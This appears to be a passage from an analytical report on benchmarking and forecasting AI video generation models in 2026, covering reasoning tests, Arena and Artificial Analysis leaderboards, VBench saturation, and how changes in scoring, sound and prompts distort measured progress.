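*From Evaluation to Enhancement* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rarer comparison, testing three versions of Alibaba's Wan models on the same three sets of problems. MME-CoF, which Guo and colleagues built, has 59 problems. V-ReasonBench has 327, each with an answer that shows in the last frame. VWG-Bench, which Luo and colleagues built, has 380, scored from 1 to 5. The last two columns show scores with Alibaba's prompt rewriter switched on.

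| Test | Wan 2.2 | Wan 2.5 | Wan 2.6-Flash | Wan 2.5 with rewriter | Wan 2.6-Flash with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoF | 1.72 | 2.62 | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| V-ReasonBench | 26.7% | 31.3% | 32.1% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| VWG-Bench | 2.13 | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.99 | 3.04 |

Wan 2.5 was clearly better than Wan 2.2 on all three tests. Wan 2.6-Flash barely improved on Wan 2.5, and with the rewriter on, it scored slightly lower on two of the three. A forecast that extrapolated the first gain would have greatly overestimated the second. However, "Flash" usually marks a faster and cheaper variant, so a full-sized Wan 2.6 might have done better.

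Here, too, a change outside the video model helped more than a new version. Luo and colleagues trained a prompt rewriter that works out the solution and describes it step by step in the prompt. It raised Wan 2.2's score on V-ReasonBench from 26.7% to 44.5%, a gain almost four times as large as the one from moving to Wan 2.5. Wan 2.2 with this rewriter also beat the newer Wan 2.6-Flash with Alibaba's own rewriter.

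### Comparing developers on VGI-Bench

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison across developers, with 27 tasks and 810 problems at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a toy car drives through a maze on a carpet. In others, a flat net folds into a solid, or objects that belong in a bag go into it while the rest stay on the table. Most pictures look like photographs, and scoring covers the whole process, not only the final frame. To save money, the researchers ran each model on half the problems.

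Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, gives each clip two marks based on frames from the video, one for completeness and one for rule-keeping. Completeness is 1 if the clip finishes the task, 0.5 if it makes real progress and 0 if it fails. The rule-keeping mark comes from a checklist, where an item with x violations earns 1/(x + 1), so one violation gives 1/2 and two give 1/3. The final score is the checklist average multiplied by completeness.

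The maze checklist has five items. Suppose the toy car reaches the goal, but a second car appears on the way. That breaks one item once, so rule-keeping is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5, or 0.9. Completeness is 1, so the clip scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the car drives correctly through half of the maze and stops, it breaks only the item that requires it to end on the goal. Rule-keeping is again 0.9, but completeness is 0.5, so the clip scores 0.45. If the car never moves, the clip scores zero, however few rules it breaks.

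A model could therefore average 45 out of 100 without solving any mazes, so He and colleagues also report the share of clips that finish the task and break no rules.

| Model | Year | Score | Flawless clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 2026 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 2026 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 2026 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 2025 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 2025 | 36.6 | 5.3% |
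| Wan 2.7 | 2026 | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2025 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2025 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 2025 | 19.1 | 1.0% |

People solved 97.1% of the problems in the same study. Their task was easier, because a participant could draw a route or describe the answer aloud, while a model had to animate every step without disturbing the scene. The participants were also all students with a background in computer science. But these advantages can't explain most of the gap between 97% and 14%.

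He and colleagues chose the tasks to suit the models of the day. Before accepting a task, they tried two of its easiest problems on several leading models, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They kept the task only if at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, and otherwise revised it. This makes the test good at separating current models, but a score of 51 doesn't measure how close a model is to human-level reasoning. The same filter applied a year earlier would have produced easier tasks, and the best model of that time might also have scored around 50. The scores can show a trend only if someone runs later models on these same tasks.

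In the table, the three commercial models from 2025 (Sora 2, Gen-4.5 and Veo 3.1) average 35.1, and the three from 2026 (Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7) average 43.6. The best score rises from 36.7 to 51.0. But the models come from different companies, so some of the gain may reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time, and Wan 2.7 scored lower than two of the 2025 models. Wan is the only series with two versions in the table, and its score rose from 21.6 for version 2.2 to 35.7 for version 2.7.

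Small differences in the table mean little. The automatic scores agreed with human judges' preferences between clips 73% of the time, and on a sample of six tasks, using all the problems instead of half changed the models' scores by up to 3.7 points. MiniMax H3 and Kling 3.0 are therefore effectively tied. Seedance 2.0's 19-point lead over Veo 3.1 is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test with a quite different design, put the models in the same order as VGI-Bench. On a scale from 0 to 1, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.499, Kling 3.0 0.392 and Veo 3.1 0.309. Its 100 computer-generated tasks, many of them abstract, are each scored by a fixed program rather than a language model, partly because six language-model judges changed their scores in 55% to 93% of cases on repeated runs over the same videos.

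The benchmarks don't agree like this on Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Sora 2 solved almost twice as many of Deng's puzzles. On VGI-Bench it led by less than five points and produced about four more flawless clips out of some 400. It was ahead on structured puzzles and on scenes that change over time, while Veo 3.1 was slightly ahead on sorting and handling objects. On VWG-Bench, Veo 3.1 led by 3.55 to 3.44. Sora 2 was probably better at puzzles with strict rules, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the two.

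### Extra training and clearer instructions

A developer can also raise these scores without building a new model. In tests by He and colleagues, a copy of Wan 2.2 that other researchers had trained further on about a million synthetic puzzles scored 40.2 on VGI-Bench, compared with 21.6 for the original and 35.7 for Wan 2.7. Its score rose by 40 points on tasks that closely resembled the training puzzles, but only 6 on tasks that didn't. When Xu and colleagues trained nine models on their own puzzles, the average gain was also larger on familiar kinds of task (0.40) than on new ones (0.18).

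The next jump on a reasoning test may depend on whether a company decides to train its model for puzzles, and forecasters can't predict that decision from the dates and scores of earlier versions. A company that sells tools for making advertisements and films has little reason to teach its model to solve mazes, so a flat score between two versions may reflect the company's priorities more than a technical limit.

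Clearer instructions help less when a benchmark scores the whole process. He and colleagues tried prompts that spelled out the full solution. Some models, mainly commercial ones, improved but often still couldn't render the steps. Luo and colleagues obtained a large gain from their rewriter. The results probably differ because V-ReasonBench checks only the last frame, so a model can pass by jumping straight to the correct answer, while VGI-Bench penalises the jump.

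He and colleagues also decoded videos from four open models while the videos were still partly noise, to see which solution each clip was heading for. Between any two of the stages they compared, fewer than 1% of clips changed from a wrong solution to a right one, while up to a quarter changed from one wrong solution to another. If commercial models behave the same way, running the generation process for longer won't correct mistakes.

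### Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5

By November 2026, Google and ByteDance had both replaced the models in these comparisons. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer et al., 2026) compared Gemini Omni 1.1 with Seedance 2.5 on eight tests, including 9×9 mazes, a version of the ball-and-ramp test and a set of 50 tasks from VBVR-Pro. Google's model made smaller errors on six. Seedance 2.5 was better at tracing a chosen object through a video when both models were given one example, and came close to Google's model at marking the joints of a moving person.

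The study mainly examines in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. One deliberately unusual task was to swap and shift the colours of a picture by a fixed rule. Given only a written description of the rule, Gemini Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged. A single example lowered its error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts. Examples helped less with reasoning. On the VBVR-Pro tasks, five examples reduced the error slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. On mazes, Gemini Omni 1.1 needed five examples before its improvement was statistically clear, and extra examples sometimes made Seedance 2.5 worse because it mixed up their layouts.

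These results can't be used to continue the trend from Veo 2 to Veo 3 because the test changed. The 9×9 mazes now look like aerial photographs of hedge mazes with a person walking through them, and the score measures how closely the person's path overlaps the correct one. A nearly correct path earns most of the marks, whereas in 2025 it would have failed. Hochlehnert and colleagues also left out Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, so we can't tell from the study how much either company's models improved.

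One test outside reasoning includes both Seedance versions. *OmniVBench* (2026) measures how well a model follows reference pictures and clips when it makes a new video. Seedance 2.5 scored 72.7, Seedance 2.0 scored 70.9, and Gemini Omni scored 70.8. The gain of less than two points between Seedance versions suggests a modest upgrade, although puzzle-solving may improve at a different pace.

The lead on VBVR-Pro tasks seems to have passed from Seedance to Google within months. Seedance 2.0 was well ahead of Veo 3.1 in the August results, and Gemini Omni 1.1 was ahead of Seedance 2.5 in November. The later study used only half as many of the tasks, and its researchers work for Google, so the reversal needs an outside check. If it holds up, forecasting one company's models requires different data from forecasting the best model on the market. Google's models appear to have stalled at Veo 3.1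 and then advanced with Gemini Omni, but someone free to switch developers could have used Seedance 2.0 in between.

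## The Arena text-to-video leaderboard during 2026

Arena's voters judge how a clip looks and sounds, which matters more than mazes to most people who use video models. The top rating on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard was flat in the winter of 2025–26, rose by almost 150 points between early March and early June 2026, and then rose slowly. The leader on 1 December 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, would win about 73% of votes against the leader of 12 January.

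### A flat winter and a steep spring

| Date | Leader | Rating | Expected share of votes against the leader of 12 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Veo 3.1 or Veo 3.1 Fast | 1386 ± 14 | 52% |
| 12 January 2026 | Veo 3.1 or Veo 3.1 Fast | 1370 ± 17 | – |
| 27 January | Veo 3.1, level with Sora 2 Pro | 1370 ± 14 | 50% |
| 6 March | Veo 3.1 (1080p) | 1381 ± 16 | 52% |
| 12 May | Seedance 2.0 | 1457 ± 9 | 62% |
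| 10 June | Gemini Omni Flash | 1527 ± 14 | 71% |
| 1 December | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1541 | 73% |

Arena's snapshots from January to May give each model's developer but not its name, so the names must come from other copies of the leaderboard from known dates. CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026) lists the March ratings with model names, and Agentpedia (2026) reproduces the June table. SiliconFlow's *Text to Video Models* (2025) lists Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3.1 as the top two in December 2025. The top two in mid-January were also Google's and only nine points apart, so it hardly matters which of them led.

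From 12 January to 6 March, the top rating rose by 11 points, with an error of about ±23. In seven dated copies of the leaderboard from 1 December to 6 March, it stayed between 1370 and 1392. The highest figure is from February and appears in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). In October 2025, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, *There is no god tier video model but there is something better*, had already mentioned a sense among some in the industry that progress "might be slowing", partly because OpenAI's new Sora 2 had ranked below Veo 3.

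Between 6 March and 12 May, the leaderboard grew from 37 models to 39, and the two new models took the top two places: ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, at 1457, and Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0, at 1435. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* identifies both and gives their preliminary ratings as 1460 and 1444. The best of the other 37 models stood at 1372, slightly below the top rating in March. The rise in the top rating therefore came entirely from the new models, and a forecast that extended the winter's flat trend would have missed it.

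Gemini Omni Flash then entered in June at 1527, 61 points above Seedance 2.0. That rating was preliminary and rested on only 2,649 votes. By December, it had slipped to 1511 while Seedance 2.0 had climbed to 1480, cutting the lead to 31 points. The June lead had an error of about ±16, so luck in the early votes probably doesn't explain the whole 30-point drop. Later voters may have brought prompts that suited Seedance better.

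The improvement extended well beyond the top model. On 1 December, 13 models from nine companies had ratings above 1381, the top rating in March, and the highest-ranked version of Veo 3.1 had fallen to 15th.

### Whether the scale moved

Six models have ratings in both the March and December tables, which gives an idea of how far the scale moved:

| Model | 6 March | 1 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
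| Veo 3.1 with sound (Google) | 1371 | 1364 | -7 |
| Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 1367 | 1368 | +1 |
| Grok Imagine Video 720p (xAI) | 1358 | 1340 | -18 |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | 1347 | 1325 | -22 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 1255 | 1257 | +2 |
| P-Video (Pruna) | 1180 | 1207 | +27 |

These models lost 3 points on average, so the scale as a whole barely moved. But individual models' scores changed by up to 27 points, and Seedance 2.0 gained 23 between May and December. A difference of about 20 points between two snapshots is therefore weak evidence that anything improved.

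In the December table, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Veo 3.1 by 177 points. This lead implies that it would win 73% of votes between the two models, the same share as in the comparison across eleven months.

Ratings were least stable in January. Sora 2 Pro gained 29 points in the 15 days to 27 January, rising from 1341 to 1370, which was more than Google gained from its last upgrade of the year. The top Veo rating was 1370 at both the start and end of that period. Arena changed its vote filters on 13 January, and on 21 January it began counting votes from its website as well as from Discord. On Discord, people could vote on clips that someone else had requested, but on the website only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. The new voters and filters probably explain most of Sora 2 Pro's gain.

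### Upgrade by upgrade at Google and Kling

The next table lists individual upgrades to Google's models and Kuaishou's Kling series, with the ratings before and after each one. Both ratings come from the same snapshot, except for the upgrade to Kling 4.0, which needs one from each. The older models use the March snapshot, and the Gemini Omni versions use December's.

| Upgrade | Dates | Interval | Points gained |
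|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 to Veo 3, both silent | Announced 16 December 2024 and 20 May 2025 | 155 days | 91 |
| Veo 3 to Veo 3.1, both with sound | Announced 20 May 2025; on Arena 20 October 2025 | At most 153 days | 30 |
| Veo 3.1 to Gemini Omni Flash | On Arena 20 October 2025; announced 19 May 2026 | At least 211 days | 147 |
| Gemini Omni Flash to 1.1 | Announced 19 May and 27 August 2026 | 100 days | 3 |
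| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to 1.2 | On Arena 27 August 2026 and between 26 October and 1 December | 60 to 96 days | 27 |
| Kling 2.1 Master to 2.5 Turbo | On Arena 6 August and 13 October 2025 | 68 days | 53 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo to 2.6 Pro | On Arena 13 October and 12 December 2025 | 60 days | -2 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro to 4.0 | On Arena 12 December 2025 and between 26 October and 1 December 2026 | 318 to 354 days | 286 |

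Some of the intervals are only bounds. Google must have announced Veo 3.1 by the day it appeared on Arena, so the announcement came at most 153 days after Veo 3's. Kling 2.1 Master was probably on the leaderboard when Arena opened it on 6 August 2025, because the changelog has no later entry for its arrival. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Kling 4.0 don't appear in the changelog up to 26 October 2026, but both were in the table on 1 December.

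The time between releases is a weak predictor of the size of the gain. Two of Google's upgrades took about five months each, and one gained three times as many points as the other. Across the four shorter intervals, of roughly two to three months, gains ranged from 0 to 53 points. Google's largest gain, 147 points, took about seven months, but its monthly rate was still more than 20 times that of the 3-point gain that followed.

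A lead of 3 points corresponds to 50.4% of votes, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 50,000 direct votes. Version 1.1 may still have been a worthwhile upgrade. Google presented it mainly as a way to make longer and more controlled videos. When extending a clip, version 1.1 can use the previous 10 seconds, while earlier models used only the last second. Arena's voters compare single clips made from a text prompt, so they wouldn't see that improvement.

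Veo 3.1 scored 30 points higher than Veo 3, with an error of about ±18, so the gain was small but probably real. Veo 3.1 did no better than Veo 3 on Deng's 75 puzzles. Google may have worked on picture and sound more than on reasoning, or there may have been too few puzzles to show a small gain.

The size of the improvement from Veo 3.1 to Gemini Omni Flash also depends on the task. In the June text-to-video table, Gemini Omni Flash was 158 points ahead of the best version of Veo 3.1. At animating a picture, it led the versions of Veo 3.1 by only 71 to 95 points, according to Agentpedia. It was level with Seedance 2.0 on that task and 30 points behind it at editing existing videos.

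Kuaishou released Kling 4.0, which can generate 30 seconds of video at once, in stages. It announced the model on 28 September 2026 and gave some subscribers a lighter version that day (杨, *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*). The full model went live on 15 October (杨, 2026, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*) and began to open to developers on 21 October (温, 2026, *Kling 4.0 API正式首发上线*). The version on Arena is dated 3 November.

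The 286-point gain covers two upgrades, because Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 in between and Arena didn't rate it on this leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* allows a rough estimate of the missing score, since it puts Kling 3.0 Pro one point below Veo 3.1. If Arena's voters had agreed, Kling 3.0 would have scored about 1365 on Arena's leaderboard, and each upgrade would have gained around 140 points.

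Much of Kling's improvement was also catching up. Its best model was 160 points behind the leader in March and 36 behind in December. A company that starts far behind can copy methods that already work elsewhere, so its gains are a poor guide to how fast the leading model will improve.

### How much of the gain was sound

Veo 3 can make clips with or without sound, and Arena rated both versions, so the March ratings, with names from CodeSOTA, give a fairly clean estimate of how much voters favor sound. Veo 3 scored 1341 with sound and 1257 without it, a gap of 84 points. For Veo 3 Fast, a quicker and cheaper variant, the gap was 100 points. Each gap has an error of about ±16. Across both models, sound added roughly 90 points, which means the version with sound would win about 63% of votes against the silent one.

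Sound mattered a little less on the image-to-video leaderboard, where OpenEnvision Lab reports February gaps of 77 points for Veo 3 and 66 points for Veo 3 Fast.

Sound accounts for almost half of the apparent improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3. Veo 2, which was silent, scored 1166 in March. Veo 3 with sound scored 175 points higher, and 84 of those points came from the sound. The other 91 are the gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3 without sound, and the same gain on the picture-to-video leaderboard is 90. A forecaster should treat the gain from sound separately, because a developer can add sound to a silent model only once. Better sound might earn more points later, but there's no reason to expect another 84.

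CodeSOTA gives a larger estimate of the effect of sound, based on a 124-point gap between Veo 3.1 with sound and Veo 3 without it. But that comparison also includes the upgrade from Veo 3 to 3.1 and a higher resolution. CodeSOTA also wrongly describes Sora 2 Pro, which generates sound, as a silent model.

Resolution seems to have mattered much less than sound. In March, the 1080p version of Veo 3.1 scored 10 points higher than the standard version, and for Veo 3.1 Fast the difference was 12 points. Both differences are within the margin of error.

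Adding sound can't explain the rise in May, because Veo 3.1 already had sound when Seedance 2.0 overtook it. It is less clear whether Gemini Omni Flash's clips on Arena had sound. Arena labels Veo 3.1 "Audio" but doesn't label the Omni models that way. According to Agentpedia, Google's documentation describes clips with sound, while some people who tried the model before its general release reported silent ones. If the clips on Arena were silent, Gemini Omni Flash beat Veo 3.1 by 147 points without the advantage of sound, and the picture improved by more than the rating suggests.

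### Better clips at a lower price

A model can also improve by getting cheaper, which ratings don't measure. Arena's December table lists a median cost per video of $0.70 for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and $3.20 for Veo 3.1. The newer model cost 78% less and would still win 73% of votes against the older one.

Veo 3.1 Fast already offered part of that saving. Artificial Analysis lists Veo 3.1 at $24 a minute, or $3.20 for eight seconds, and Veo 3.1 Fast at $9 a minute, or $1.20 for eight seconds. The Fast version scored only 5 points lower than the standard one, both there and on Arena in March. For Veo 3.1 Fast users, moving to Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cut the cost of a clip by about 42%.

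Cost per video also depends on its length. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash costs about $0.10 a second at 720p, according to TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*, so its median cost of $1.00 per video on Arena would pay for ten seconds. The median of $0.70 for version 1.2 could mean that Google lowered the price per second, or that the typical clip was seven seconds long.

In December, the best model with a listed cost below $0.70 was Grok Imagine Video, at $0.56. It was rated 201 points below Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which cost $0.70, and would lose 76% of votes against it.

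Newer models aren't always cheaper. Seedance 2.5 cost $2.31 per video, compared with $1.66 for Seedance 2.0. These are also customer prices, which a company may cut to win customers without any improvement in the technology. Computing costs would measure technical progress better, but developers rarely publish them.

### Do developers tune their models to the voters?

A high place on Arena is good advertising, so developers have a reason to build models that win votes there, even if the models get no better at anything else. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), which announces an image model, also advertises a 79-point gain over the previous version. A video developer might find that Arena's voters like saturated colours or dramatic music and train its next model to produce more of them. This would raise the model's rating, though a film editor might see no improvement.

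Developers can also inflate a rating by privately testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. A few companies did this on Arena's chatbot leaderboard and could withdraw scores they didn't like. But luck can add only a limited number of points. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with an error of ±14 points, like Gemini Omni Flash in June, the best score will be about 11 points too high on average. That could explain the whole 3-point gain of Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and a good part of the 27-point gain of version 1.2, but not a gain of 147 points.

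Arena's "preliminary" label gives some warning of such luck. Gemini Omni Flash had the label in June and had lost 16 points by December. Arena also discards votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary and votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity. In January 2026, it began removing duplicate votes from the video leaderboards. These rules deal with noise and cheating, but they can't stop a developer from training a model to please voters, because the votes for such a model are honest.

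A better check is whether a gain also appears on tests the developer had less reason to tune for. Seedance 2.0 passes this check. In May it led the best version of Veo 3.1 by 85 points on Arena. It also led Veo 3.1 by 117 points on Artificial Analysis, which uses different prompts and voters, and was well ahead on two tests of visual reasoning, where attractive colours don't raise the score.

The evidence for Gemini Omni Flash is thinner. In Google's own tests, people preferred it to its rivals on 1,003 prompts published by Meta, but it only tied for first with Grok Imagine and Kling on 355 tasks that started from a picture, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. A video creator known as Alpha Mom ranked it behind Seedance 2.0 in both action scenes that Agentpedia describes. In one, she needed seven attempts to get a usable clip from Gemini Omni Flash and four from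 Seedance 2.0. Two scenes are much weaker evidence than thousands of votes, but they are a reason to doubt that Google's lead over Seedance applies to every kind of video. Gemini Omni Flash's lead over its predecessor, Veo 3.1, looks more secure, since Veo 3.1 was in only one of the two comparisons and came last of four.

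## Three tests that can hide or distort progress

Arena's scale stayed fairly steady during 2026, but other tests are harder to compare over time. Artificial Analysis changed its leaderboard so much that year that, on the published figures, one company's new models look worse than the ones they replaced. VBench, an automatic test that researchers often use, gives almost the same score to models that viewers find very different. In a dancing test run by two news organisations, four leading models scored zero, although their clips looked much better than those of a year earlier.

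### A leaderboard that changes its own rules

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis based its ratings on votes from users of its website. By late November, it had moved to version 2.1 of its test, which counts votes from its screened evaluators but not from the public. About one matchup in five is a check, with an answer that nearly everyone agrees on. If an evaluator fails the checks, the company throws out all the votes from that session.

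The evaluators judge clips made from 1,000 prompts, or 500 on the silent ranking. Each prompt combines one of ten uses, such as advertising or film, with one of ten abilities, such as physics or lip sync, and the matchups cover the combinations evenly. The clips last 10 seconds, and a model that can't make one that long is judged on the longest clip it can make. The company also equalizes the volume across clips so no model wins by being louder.

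Artificial Analysis retires a prompt when votes show that it no longer separates models, or when people no longer write prompts like it. It also drops some models and then ignores every vote that involved them. Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), set at 1,000, has replaced ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro as the anchor.

Lightricks' LTX-2.3 shows how these changes affect a series of ratings. It comes in a Fast and a Pro version, and Lightricks followed it with LTX-2.5 in August. The November ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks models that anyone can download.

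| Model | Released | Rating in June 2026 | Rating in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | February 2026 | 1093 | 1000 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | March 2026 | 976 | 836 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | March 2026 | 958 | 885 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | August 2026 | – | 939 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | August 2026 | – | 938 |

Much of the fall in the first three rows comes from the new anchor. Kling 3.0 dropped by 93 points because Artificial Analysis set its score to 1,000, so the drop is not evidence about Kling's quality.

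The new anchor shifts every rating by the same amount, so it can't be why the two versions of LTX-2.3 changed places. Fast led Pro by 18 points in June and trailed it by 49 in November. That swing of 67 points, with an error of about ±26, is very unlikely to be luck. Lightricks had released both models in March and they probably hadn't changed, but the voters and the prompts were different. Artificial Analysis writes its prompts to be hard for the best models, with large movements and several subjects interacting, and the Pro version may cope better with those. The professional evaluators may also notice faults that visitors to the website overlook. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

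Now suppose a forecaster wants to know how much Lightricks improved its models between LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5. There are at least three ways to work it out:

| Calculation | Gain, Fast | Gain, Pro |
|---|---|---|
| November rating of LTX-2.5 minus June rating of LTX-2.3 | -37 | -20 |
| The same, with each rating measured from Kling 3.0 | +56 | +73 |
| Both ratings from November | +103 | +53 |

The first calculation is wrong because it mixes two scales. The second corrects for the anchor but still compares results from different prompts and voters. The third is the best measure of the upgrade, though it reflects only the judgments of November's evaluators on November's prompts. The releases were about five months apart, so the monthly rate for the Fast version ranges from -7 to +21 points, depending on the calculation.

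A fixed number can't reliably convert old ratings into new ones, as it can when statisticians link two price indexes, because the three models that appear in both snapshots give different numbers. The amount to subtract from a June rating is 93 points based on Kling 3.0, 73 based on LTX-2.3 Pro, and 140 based on LTX-2.3 Fast. That range of 67 points is wider than the whole gain of LTX-2.5 Pro.

Dropping models from a leaderboard can also hide progress. LTX-2, which Lightricks released in October 2025, was on the June leaderboard but not the November one, so the new scale can't show the gain from LTX-2 to LTX-2.5. Removing a model can also change the ratings of those that remain, because models do better against some rivals than their overall ratings would predict, and worse against others. If a model did unusually well against a rival that is removed, its rating tends to fall.

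These breaks can come close together. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was still on the old scale, with Seedance 2.0 at 1,191. By the autumn, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* had replaced it, with Kling 3.0 fixed at 1,000. By December, the image ranking had reached version 2.1. A monthly series would have had at least two breaks in little more than three months.

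Even within one snapshot, the gap between two models can depend on whether the clips have sound. In June, Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points on silent clips (1357 to 1273), which would give it 62% of the votes between them. On clips with sound, the two were tied at 1211, apparently because Seedance's soundtracks made up for its weaker picture. Results in the spring were also mixed. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that HappyHorse led three of Artificial Analysis' four video categories, while Seedance was narrowly ahead on Arena.

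Testing with or without sound can also change how much an upgrade appears to improve a model. In the June ratings, LTX-2.3 Fast scored 47 points higher than LTX-2 Fast with sound (976 versus 929), but 5 points lower without it (1125 versus 1130). To a forecaster, Lightricks' progress over the five months between the two models therefore looks good in the ratings with sound and nonexistent in the silent ones.

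### Why old prompts have to go

With all this trouble, it might seem better to leave a test alone. But a preference test that never changes slowly stops measuring anything.

When two models both handle a prompt perfectly, voters have little basis for choosing and split about evenly, which pulls the two ratings together. Suppose the better model wins 76% of votes on demanding prompts, which corresponds to a lead of 200 points. If half the prompts have become too easy and split 50-50, its overall share falls to 63% and its lead to about 92 points, even though neither model has changed. On a test like that, each new release would seem to gain less than the last, and a forecaster might conclude that progress was slowing.

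Retiring the easy prompts restores the lead to 200 points. But this means that a rate in points per month partly reflects how hard the prompts are. A company that keeps replacing easy prompts with hard ones can keep the gaps between models wide for years. VGI-Bench (He et al.) has the same property by design, because it keeps only tasks on which the leading models disagreed.

Some prompts split the votes evenly because they are too easy, and others do so by chance because they have few votes. If a company retires both kinds and keeps the existing votes on the rest, those votes will slightly exaggerate the differences between models. Collecting more votes per prompt would reduce this bias.

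The video editing test is an example of how large a revision can be. In the latest version, Artificial Analysis retired 17 of 145 prompts, eight because they no longer separated models and nine because they asked for new footage instead of an edit. It also added 89 prompts, which make up about 41% of the current set. The additions probably changed the test much more than the retirements did. Votes on the retired prompts no longer count, so a model's rating can change even if nobody casts another vote on it.

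These changes help someone choosing a model today, because the prompts resemble current work, the voters are more careful, and models that nobody would buy have been removed. But they make it harder to track progress over a long period. That requires dated copies of the leaderboard, because the live page shows every model under the latest rules, and old models must stay listed long enough to be compared with new ones. LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 are both listed in November, so the gain between them can still be measured. A good compromise would be to keep a small set of old prompts alongside the new ones and test a few old models on both. The old prompts would eventually saturate, but by then the models tested on both sets would show how the two scales relate.

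### VBench: 0.78 points between Sora and Veo 3

VBench has kept the same basic design since 2023. It needs no voters. A model makes clips from 946 prompts, and programs score them on 16 dimensions, as *NOVA* (2026) explains. Seven dimensions make up the quality score, including whether the subject keeps its appearance, whether the picture flickers and how much the scene moves. The other nine make up the semantic score, which measures whether the clip matches the prompt: the right objects, colours, positions and so on. Each dimension has its own program. An object detector checks for the things the prompt mentions, for example, and a program that tracks movement between frames checks the motion. The total is:

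Total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

These are the results for three well-known models on the VBench leaderboard:

| Model | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 (Kuaishou) | 85.00 | 76.99 | 83.40 |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 85.51 | 79.35 | 84.28 |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 85.70 | 82.49 | 85.06 |

Sora and Veo 3 score only 0.78 points apart. In Arena's voting, the gap is about 190 points even without Veo 3's sound, based on OpenEnvision Lab's early-2026 figure for Sora. With that gap, Veo 3 would win roughly three in four votes against Sora.

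This problem is usually called saturation. Good models all score near the top of a test, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Parts of VBench are saturated, even though a total of 85 leaves room for improvement. Hu and colleagues note that most leading models score above 95% on basic consistency. Sora scored 98.87% on flicker and 98.74% on smoothness of motion, and Veo 3 scored 99.30% and 99.16%, so even a perfect model could score only slightly higher.

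Veo 3 improved a lot on Sora in some of the harder dimensions. It scored 82.2% at showing several objects together, compared with Sora's 70.9%, and 84.3% at placing objects correctly, compared with 74.3%. But each semantic dimension makes up only one forty-fifth of the total score, so a ten-point gain on one adds about 0.2 points. The quality score has four times as much weight as the semantic score, and the two models are only 0.19 points apart on it.

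Some of the quality dimensions can also reward a lack of movement. Gen-2, which Runway offered in December 2023, beats Veo 3 on subject and background consistency, flicker, smoothness and aesthetic quality, probably because its clips hardly move. On the dimension that measures movement, Gen-2 scored 18.9% and Veo 3 scored 72.4%. A nearly still picture is easy to keep consistent, while generating a running horse creates more chances for errors. Gen-2's total was 80.58, only 4.5 points below Veo 3's.

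Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) also note in *WorldJen* that several of VBench's programs shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels before examining it, so small faults in a hand or a face disappear. They were presenting a rival test, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, but their results support the complaint. Seven people cast 2,696 votes on clips from six models. Those votes put the models in three tiers, with Veo 3.1 Fast at the top and Wan 2.1 1.3B, a small model from Alibaba, at the bottom. On VBench, one entry for the same Wan model has a total of 84.26, level with Sora.

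The same model has a second entry, at 83.31. Alibaba's team made the clips for the higher score, and VBench's team made them for the lower one. The difference of 0.95 points is larger than the gap between Sora and Veo 3. Rewriting the prompts matters even more. VBench's team tested Alibaba's Wan 2.2 with the original prompts and with prompts improved by a language model, and the total rose from 82.61 to 84.23. The seven highest totals on the leaderboard come from clips that the developers supplied. Veo 3, in eighth place, has the highest total among the models that VBench's team ran.

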